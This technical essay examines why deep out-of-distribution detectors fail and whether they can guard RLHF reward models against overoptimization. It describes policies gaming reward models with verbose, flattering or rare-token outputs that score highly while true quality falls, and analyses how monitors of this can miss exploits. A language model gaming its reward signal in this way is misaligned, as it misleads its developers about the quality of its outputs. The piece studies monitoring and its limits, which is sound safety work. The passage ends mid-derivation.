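# Failures of Deep Out-of-Distribution Detection and What They Mean for Reward Models

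## Reward models, novelty detectors and the argument that joins them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a system learned from. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still return "cat" or "dog" when given a lorry, so engineers pair it with a novelty detector meant to flag the lorry as unlike the training data. Researchers developed many of these detectors on images and documented several ways in which the deep-learning versions fail.

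The same idea has since turned up in the training of large language models. Developers train these models to increase a score from a reward model, and people have checked that score only on certain kinds of text. As training changes the language model's writing, it may begin to produce text on which nobody has compared the score with human judgement. With a detector that caught this change, developers would know when to stop trusting the score. The argument for this use of detectors has several steps, and the known failures of detectors affect some steps more than others.

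### From human choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting language models to people's preferences, relies on the fact that picking the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a perfect one. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and choose the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

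To turn many such choices into a score, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the chance that one response beats another to the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $r$ the score. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95%. The reward model that computes $r$ is usually a language model itself. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the whole network to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the annotators'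 choices.

The network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Many detectors use the same list, so what the network keeps or discards when producing it affects both the score and the detector.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not measure the model's confidence. The labels also don't record why an answer won. In the South African example, the winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more guarded. If longer answers usually win, a network can fit the data quite well by scoring length.

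### Optimising against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers use a reward model in two main ways to get better responses from the policy.

Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, raising the probability of responses that score well. Because the score is imperfect, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximises

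$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is the KL divergence. It is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, taken over responses sampled from the new policy. The constant $\tau$ sets the weight on this divergence. Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of roughly $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

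KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare how far different optimization methods have moved a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. They also point out that a very small, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour a great deal with little KL, while changes with no bearing on the reward can produce a large KL.

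### Where the proxy and the true quality part

The paper by Gao and colleagues is also the classic measurement of what happens when optimisation goes on too long. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and used their scores as proxy rewards. They then optimised GPT-3-series policies against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

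At first both rose. Then the gold reward flattened and fell while the proxy reward went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage; both depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so the test included data they had not used to choose the form. The models are long out of date, and the gold reward was another network's output, but the shape has held up.

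Noise alone would not explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it still rises. If quality and noise vary equally, half of each proxy gain is real. So either the noise has a different distribution or there is another cause. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be out-of-distribution failure, in which optimisation pushes responses away from those the reward model saw in training and the link between proxy and gold weakens. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model infers that longer is always better, which stops being true at some point. This is their interpretation of the curves; they did not measure how unfamiliar the responses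 were.

A recent follow-up asks how much optimisation a given amount of human data can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from an idealised model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with spread $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget and $p$ the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

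$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Intuitively, the data half of the bound holds because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ matter for the given prompt. If a response never appeared in a comparison, the best guess is that it is average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$ responses, and the largest of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean.

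Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold labels and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold reward followed the square root of $\log M$ closely ($R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). Under either fit, more data extends the useful range of optimisation only slowly. They reweighted and selected samples and did not train a policy.

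Full training runs from 2026 still show the old pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer medical questions. The reward came from a cheap AI judge that checked answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, rather than from a Bradley-Terry model. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger judge from another developer graded the same answers to a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. Both grades rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's grade kept rising, to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's grade fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues do not read much into the size of the gap, since either judge may be biased. They argue that a fixed bias cannot make one curve fall while the other rises,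 but concede that the stronger judge's errors could in principle change with the policy.

None of this is visible from inside a training run. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it, training reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy. Exploits range from wordy, confident-sounding answers to strings of rare tokens that trigger a quirk in the reward model.

### How a novelty detector works

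A novelty detector consists of a sample of reference data that defines what counts as familiar, a rule that scores any new item, and a threshold on that score.

For example, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in reasoning models, measures a response's novelty against examples from UltraFeedback, the reward model's training data. The researchers run these examples through the reward model and average the resulting internal vectors into one central point. The novelty of a new response is one minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and that centre, so it is 0 if the two point the same way and grows as they diverge. Other detectors use a Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the reference data being more spread out in some directions than in others, or measure how much several reward models disagree about a response.

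What counts as "unfamiliar" depends on the reference data, which may be the reward model's training set, a sample of the starting policy's ordinary output, or only the responses that people have checked. These sets overlap but differ, and only the last is the validated region. Most papers use the term "OOD detection", while *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "novelty detection" only for the narrower case in which known classes appear in an unusual form.

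Researchers evaluate a detector by testing how well its score separates familiar items from unfamiliar ones. The most common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar item scores as stranger than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but monitoring a training run requires one, so papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%.

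This second number, FPR95, has two opposite meanings. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts familiar items as the positives. The threshold is set to let 95% of them through, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar items that also get through, which are missed alarms. Other papers count unfamiliar items as the positives. They set the threshold to catch 95% of those, and FPR95 is the share of familiar items flagged by mistake, which are false alarms. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 by the unfamiliar items that pass as familiar, but then treats it as a guide to false alarms. The version with familiar positives is still in use,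 for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

The choice of positive class can change FPR95 a lot. Suppose novelty scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar items, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar items. AUROC is 0.91 either way, but FPR95 is about 25% with familiar items as positives and about 61% with unfamiliar items as positives.

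Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare the unfamiliar items are. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses and ten of them are unfamiliar. If the detector just described were set to pass 95% of familiar items, it would catch seven or eight of the ten and also flag about 500 familiar responses. Roughly one in seventy flagged responses would be unfamiliar.

### The argument in four premises

Researchers who want to use such a detector to guard a reward model are relying, often without spelling it out, on something like this:

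1. The reward model is reliable in its validated region. For the kinds of prompts and responses on which people have checked it, a higher score goes with better quality.
2. A serious divergence between proxy and gold reward requires leaving that region.
3. A novelty detector notices the departure.
4. It does so early enough, and with few enough false alarms, for someone to act: stop the run, throw out the response, or send it to a person.

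If all four premises hold, the score can still be trusted when the detector raises no alarm, and a harmful exploit cannot go on for long without triggering one. The claim that the reward model is reliable is weaker than the claim that its score goes wrong only on responses unlike the training data. A model can be reliable on average if it scores most checked responses correctly. The second claim must also hold for the responses a policy finds under optimisation, which are selected for high scores and need not be typical.

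Others besides Gao and colleagues support the claim about departure. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that strong optimisation drives a policy into thinly covered regions of the output space, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *EvoRS* (2026) makes the more modest practical point that a reward accurate on a fixed test set may not stay informative once the policy has changed.

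*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) offers some support for the claim that a detector can notice when a policy exploits a reward model. In one case, a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The researchers compared the policy's internal activity on eight exploiting responses and eight normal ones and found clear differences between the groups. Because they already knew which responses were which, the result does not show that a detector would have found the exploitation unaided.

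Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume that a reward model is accurate only on typical responses and treat exploits as out-of-distribution. As a detector, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses from the starting policy. They treat a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unfamiliar, and subtract a multiple of the squared error from the reward.

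They tried this with best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks far from the detector's training prompts, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Choosing by the novelty score alone did better than either there, ending at 22.1%, so some of the benefit may come from preferring typical answers rather than from spotting exploits.

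*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives engineers similar but looser advice. It recommends watching for shifts in the score distribution, disagreement among verifiers, and responses with unusually high reward but weak independent support.

A novelty detector is attractive partly because of cost. Yang and colleagues report that their stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, so they could afford to use it only at intervals, and human experts cost even more. A detector can run on every response, and the expensive check can be kept for the responses it flags. A detector also needs no catalogue of exploits. Yu and colleagues stress that collecting good, ordinary responses is fairly easy, while listing every way to fool a reward model is hopeless. A detector could also be more selective than a limit on KL divergence, which constrains the whole policy.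 Yu and colleagues criticise earlier work of that kind for blocking unusual answers that were better.

A working detector would also show when to collect fresh labels. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected benefit of periodically retraining the reward model. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their reinforcement-learning curve predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay fixed and that distances add up across stages. A developer who retrains on a fixed schedule has to guess $k$. With a reliable detector, the developer could instead collect new labels when the policy starts to move beyond the kinds of output people have checked.

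## New, uncertain and wrongly scored: three properties a detector can confuse

Someone monitoring a training run wants to find the responses that the reward model scores wrongly. A novelty detector finds responses unlike its reference data, and many detectors do this indirectly, by measuring how unsure a network is. A response can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

### Three definitions

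A response is *new* if it comes from a different distribution than the reference data. This is a fact about its source. A starting policy and a trained policy can write the same sentence, so the text alone gives only a probability that it is new. Bayes' rule says how large:

$$P(\text{new}\mid y)=\frac{q\,p_{\text{new}}(y)}{q\,p_{\text{new}}(y)+(1-q)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $q$ is the share of new responses in the pool, and $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the new source and the reference source write $y$. If half the pool is new and the new source is 50 times as likely to write $y$, the probability that $y$ came from the new source is about 98%. A detector built only from familiar data has no estimate of $p_{\text{new}}$, so researchers have to decide what counts as new. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues,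 2022) notes that image researchers treat held-out test pictures as familiar by convention. Only the training pictures are indisputably familiar.

A network is *uncertain* when its probabilities are spread over several answers. For reward models, the relevant probability is the Bradley-Terry one that a response beats its rival, and a developer can compare it across several reward models. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

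$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 nats for a fair coin, and $\theta$ ranges over the reward models. If two reward models both assign a probability of 50%, the total is 0.69 and all of it is ambiguity. If one assigns 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, so the total is still 0.69, but 0.49 of it is disagreement. If both assign 95%, the total falls to 0.20 with no disagreement, though both models can still be wrong.

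Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network as the set of inputs on which its output matches the truth. Reward scores need a slightly different definition because they are meaningful only in comparison with each other. A response is *wrongly scored* if the reward model ranks it above a response to the same prompt that careful judges consider better, or below one they consider worse. A policy exploits the first kind of error. Whether a response is wrongly scored depends on the reward model, so retraining the model changes the set of errors even when the reference data stay the same.

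### Four kinds of response

Suppose people have checked a reward model on ordinary helpful answers in plain prose, and a user asks how many days there are from 3 March to 1 April. The right answer is 29. The reward model gives all four of these invented responses a high score.

| | Rightly scored | Wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "It is 28 days to 31 March and one more to 1 April, so 29 days." | "March has 31 days. Take away 3 and you get 28 days." |
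| **New** | The response gives 28, recounts week by week, finds the slip and corrects it to 29. None of the checked answers ever revised itself. | A page of praise for the question and assurances of accuracy, with no number in it. |

Developers hope training will produce responses like the self-correcting answer. A policy can improve without any new kind of response by writing its best familiar answers more often. As in the idealised model of Aouad and colleagues, this improvement stops once the policy always picks the best response that people have already compared. Any further gain has to come from new responses that the reward model scores correctly. A perfect novelty detector flags all of these responses, so a developer who discards everything it flags also loses that gain.

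Guérin and colleagues report figures for the same problem in image classification. Their classifier sorted pictures into ten kinds of object and was right on 93.7% of the originals. It was right on 80.4% when they doubled the brightness, 55.2% when they tripled it, and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. It is hard to say at which brightness the pictures become out-of-distribution. If doubled brightness counts, a perfect novelty detector rejects all the doubled pictures, discarding about four correct answers for every wrong one. It also accepts all the originals, including the 6.3% that the classifier gets wrong. In an even mix of original and doubled pictures, the detector would accept about a quarter of the classifier's errors.

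A perfect novelty detector would pass the confident answer of 28 days, because that answer comes from the same distribution as the reference data. A real detector set to flag 5% of familiar responses would catch about one in twenty such answers, unless its false alarms happened to cluster on wrong answers. It would then be picking up something other than novelty. Training can also make such answers more common while each one remains typical of what people checked.

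One partial remedy is to remove the examples that the network gets wrong before fitting the detector. Guérin and colleagues advise this and report that it trains better monitors. For a reward model, that would mean dropping the responses that it ranks against the annotators' choices. This helps only if wrongly scored responses look different from rightly scored ones, and it doesn't remove any case where the annotators made the same mistake as the model.

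The same researchers tested six detectors with two network designs on 27 test sets of unseen objects, distorted pictures and deliberate attacks. They concluded that a detector that spots novelty very well can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking detectors by how well they spot novelty does not identify the one best at catching errors.

### What common detectors measure instead

Even if newness were the right target, many detectors would miss it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the two most common families measure other things. Feature-based detectors, such as those that use a Mahalanobis distance, test whether a classifier's internal representation of an input is far from its representations of the training data. Confidence-based detectors use the classifier's output probabilities, which show which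 known label fits best and by how much.

Their standard case is a classifier that has seen only cats and dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane. In training, it learned just the features that separate cats from dogs. If the aeroplane shares some of those features, such as a tail fin that resembles a pointed ear, the classifier returns "cat" with high confidence. It has no output for "neither", and its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two class scores, so scores of 6 and 1 give cat a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of −10 and −15. Measuring distance in the representation does not help if the aeroplane's representation is close to those of cats, and Li and colleagues found real cases of this kind of overlap.

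The Bradley-Terry formula has the same property, so it can give a strong preference between two responses that are both gibberish.

Confidence-based detectors confuse *label uncertainty*, doubt about which known answer is correct, with *distribution uncertainty*, doubt about whether the input comes from the familiar source. Li and colleagues show this confusion in both directions. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, contain several objects, so more than one label fits. Classifiers have low confidence on these photographs even though they come from the training distribution, and the AUROC for telling them apart from pictures of unseen objects was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, a class they had never seen, as about familiar pictures.

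The same distinctions apply to reward models. Two equally good answers to an everyday question give a preference probability of 50%, which is the maximum label uncertainty, even though neither answer is novel. If the network scores by length, it may assign a 99% probability that a response ten times longer than any annotators saw is better than the alternative.

A common suggestion is to detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing several models, since disagreement reflects a lack of data. Li and colleagues reply that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs such as aeroplanes remain as common as before. When they modelled uncertainty only in a classifier's last layer, detection got worse as training data grew. But the last layer is linear, and enough data in one region determines a linear function everywhere. Full networks have more freedom to disagree far from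 their data, so the result applies most directly to ensembles that save compute by sharing one network across several reward outputs.

They also tried giving the classifier an explicit "something else" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else", was good at detecting bottles and cans, because they resemble cups, but bad at detecting hamsters and mice. A detector trained on known reward exploits would probably have similar trouble detecting new kinds of exploits.

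Li and colleagues call the use of classifiers trained only on familiar data to detect novelty "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim on every benchmark, since they acknowledge that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well and that larger pretrained networks do better. But the criticism does apply to reward guards, because both the cosine score in *Pessimism's Paradox* and the prediction error that Yu and colleagues use are computed from a reward model's internal activity, and a reward model learns the features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

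### Semantic and covariate shift

An input can be new in two ways. In *covariate shift*, the input looks different from the training data but still belongs to a known class, as when a cat-dog classifier trained on photographs receives a cartoon cat. In *semantic shift*, the input belongs to none of the known classes, so no available answer is correct, as when the same classifier receives a photograph of an aeroplane.

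Guérin and colleagues point out that under semantic shift no input can be both new and correctly classified, because the classifier has no correct label to give. A benchmark of unseen classes therefore makes novelty detection look closer to error detection than it is elsewhere. Under covariate shift, the classifier may be right or wrong on a new input, so detecting novelty is not enough to identify errors.

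Reward models face covariate shift almost all the time. They give a score to any text, and nearly every response has some true quality that the score can match or miss. There are exceptions, such as prompts on which annotators share no standard of quality, but for most unfamiliar responses the model could give a correct score. Reward models have no close counterpart to the aeroplane example, where detecting novelty would have been enough.

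Covariate shift also makes detection harder. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that detectors react more strongly to corrupted photographs of familiar objects than to clean photographs of unseen objects. Using a classifier trained on the same dataset of ten object types that Guérin and colleagues used, *TrustLoRA* (2025) found that covariate shift made correct and incorrect predictions much harder to tell apart. By analogy, a reward guard could respond to a harmless change in formatting yet give little indication of whether the score is still right.

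Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a miss. Li and colleagues trained a language model to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested detectors on SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar items, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI items, so they failed completely at detecting novelty. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have labeled many of those pairs correctly, and a detector meant to catch errors should accept those. *ImageNet-OOD* defines new-class detection as accepting every input that still has a known label, and failure detection as accepting only the inputs that the model gets right.

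### What learnability theorems prove

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) asks when any detection method could succeed. The learner sees only a sample of familiar data and must produce a rule for test data that mixes familiar and unfamiliar examples in an unknown proportion. The paper calls detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

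They prove that detection is not learnable without restrictions on those pairs. Overlap between the two sources can make it impossible to determine the better label. Suppose some responses could have come from either source, and these make up 20% of familiar responses and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Calling these shared responses familiar gives fewer errors only if unfamiliar responses make up less than about 29% of the stream, and the learner has neither unfamiliar data nor that proportion.

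Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the family of possible rules has finite VC dimension (a limit on flexibility that is enough to make ordinary classification learnable) and contains rules that accept infinitely many points. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. They suggest that near shift may often be unlearnable because it can involve overlap, whereas far shift, with a fixed gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, is learnable under suitable conditions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend the impossibility results to AUROC. They advise designing detectors for the case at hand rather than expecting a universal one.

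Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. Fang and colleagues require a sample size that works for all the distributions at once. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider *non-uniform* learning, in which the sample size may depend on the distribution that turns up. Several negative results become positive:

| Assumption about the data | Sample size may vary with the distribution | One sample size for all distributions |
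|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions do not overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known width separates them | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one density is smooth to a known degree | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
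| No overlap, convex familiar region, and familiar data spread continuously | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

If we know that unfamiliar data never come within a distance $\tau$ of familiar data, the detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of some training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar item, and it rejects fewer familiar items as the training set grows.

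The proof that non-overlap alone is not enough also disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. It uses rules that accept every point of an interval except one, where the unfamiliar data lie. A detector cannot locate that point from any finite sample of familiar data. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can guarantee an error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of unfamiliar items. With one unfamiliar item in ten, this bound is 0.09, and accepting everything already gives an error of 0.10.

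These theorems have mixed implications for a reward guard. A language model normally gives every possible string some probability, so the outputs of the starting and trained policies always overlap, and a policy that changes gradually begins with complete overlap. This is the unfavourable case in the theorems. But the theorems assume a learner who sees no unfamiliar data, whereas the developer can sample from the trained policy at any time. The theorems are also worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data are better behaved than the distributions in the proofs. Even where detection is learnable, the learner detects novelty, which does not solve the problem of the 28-day answer.

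### What a defender can reply

Novelty detection can be useful even though novelty and error are different properties, as long as wrongly scored responses are more common among flagged responses than among the rest, by enough to make checking them worthwhile. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual rationale for systems such as vision-based aircraft landing, which is that networks do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. Guérin and colleagues' brightness figures fit this pattern. The classifier was wrong on 6.3% of the original pictures and 19.6% of those with doubled brightness, so a reviewer who looked only at the brighter pictures would find errors about three times as often as one who looked only at the originals.

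Optimisation may strengthen the link between novelty and wrong scores in reward models. Training pushes a policy towards outputs that score highly, and in regions where few scores have been checked, some of the highest will be mistakes. The gain Yu and colleagues got from penalising novelty is consistent with this.

Developers can measure the correlation for a given reward model and policy. They would need reliable judgements on a random sample of the policy's responses, including ones that the detector passed. If people check only flagged responses, they can count the false alarms, but they will miss familiar responses that the reward model scored wrongly.

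Developers can use those judgements to plot a risk-coverage curve, which Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend for image classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They remove the most novel responses first and track the error rate among those that remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are wrongly scored, and the developers remove the most novel 200. If novelty is unrelated to error, about 80 errors remain among 800 responses, and the rate is still about 10%. If 60 of the errors are among the 200 removed, the rate falls to 5%. Averaging the error rate over all possible cut-offs gives a single number for comparing detectors.

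That comparison should include simple baselines. When Jaeger and colleagues compared many methods across many kinds of shift, the simplest baseline, the classifier's highest output probability, performed best overall. For a reward guard, simple baselines include response length and the reward score itself. If flagging the highest-scoring responses finds as many errors as the novelty detector does, the detector adds nothing.

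Developers also have to repeat the measurement during training, because a correlation found at one checkpoint can be absent or reversed at another. New responses may mostly be improvements early on and mostly exploits later. If the policy's reward includes a penalty for novelty, as in the method of Yu and colleagues, training favours exploits that look familiar, which weakens the correlation the penalty depends on.

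## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar data as more likely

Generative models seem to avoid the blind spots of a classifier's features because they are trained to fit the whole distribution of the data. They assign every input a likelihood, and an input with a low likelihood ought to be unfamiliar. Christopher Bishop proposed flagging such inputs as early as 1994. Developers who want to protect a reward model from unfamiliar responses already have a generative model of text in the starting policy, which assigns a probability to any response.

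### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

In 2018, three research groups found that this idea can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each image in both sets is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).

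The usual unit for image likelihoods is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of dimensions, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 images held out of training and 2.39 on the house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image on average.

The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, and one trained on celebrity faces did the same for house numbers. It also happened with two other kinds of generative model: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones much as a language model predicts words, and the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher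 likelihood, so the effect runs one way. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows did not help either. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used low likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN's images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.075, far worse than guessing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got 0.158 with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Flagging high likelihoods instead would catch the house numbers. But low likelihood under PixelCNN++ detected Gaussian noise perfectly and pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes reasonably well (0.75 to 0.76), and the reversed rule would miss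 most of both.

### Density and the typical set

A much simpler model shows how a likelihood can be exactly right and still mislead. Let the familiar data come from a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and suppose we know this distribution perfectly. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

so the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Familiar points have an average squared distance of 3,072, which puts them at a radius of about 55.

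Test data from a Gaussian with the same centre and variance 0.25 have an average squared distance of 768 from that centre, which gives a radius of about 28. Their log density under the model is (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats higher on average than that of familiar data. The log density of familiar points has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so the unfamiliar points average about 29 standard deviations above the familiar mean. A rule that flags only low likelihoods would miss them.

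The familiar distribution would almost never produce such a point. The density near radius 28 is higher by a factor of $e^{1152}$, but there is far less space there. Halving the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, or about $e^{2129}$. The extra density makes up for only part of that loss, so the chance that a familiar point falls within radius 28 is at most about $e^{-977}$.

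Samples from a distribution fall in a region that information theorists call the *typical set*. It contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood, or *surprisal*, is close to the distribution's average surprisal, which is its entropy. For the Gaussian, the typical set is a thin shell around radius 55, far from the centre, where density is highest. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that the SVHN house numbers likewise have high likelihood but lie outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10. They point out that such a model never generates anything that looks like SVHN, even though it assigns SVHN higher likelihood.

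### Why the likelihood is high there

An identity helps to sort out the rival explanations. If data come from a distribution $q$ and a model $p$ scores them, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The average surprisal of the unfamiliar data is their entropy plus their divergence from the model. In the Gaussian example this is 2,230 + 977 = 3,207 nats, against 4,359 for the familiar data. The divergence is large, but the unfamiliar data have so little entropy that the model still rates them as more likely. This can happen with any sufficiently simple data.

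The 2018 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues gives a version of this in terms of variance. They expand the log-likelihood to second order around the mean of the training data and assume that the two datasets share that mean. The average advantage of the unfamiliar data is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\big\}$$

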